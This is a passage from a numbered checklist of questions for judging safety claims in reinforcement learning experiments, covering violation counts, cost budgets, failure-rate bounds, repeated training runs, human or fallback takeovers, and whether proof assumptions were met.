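2. Does the count of violations start with the first data collected, and does it include the final tests?
3. Are the average cost, the share of runs over budget and the worst single run all available?
4. If there were no failures in n final trials, is 3/n below the failure rate that the application can tolerate?
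5. How many times did the researchers repeat the training, and what happened in the worst repetition?
6. How often and for how long did a person or fallback policy take over, and did the final tests allow this?
7. What did the agent have at the start, including simulators, recorded failures and hand-written controllers?
8. If the claim rests on a proof or a confidence bound, did the experiment meet its assumptions?
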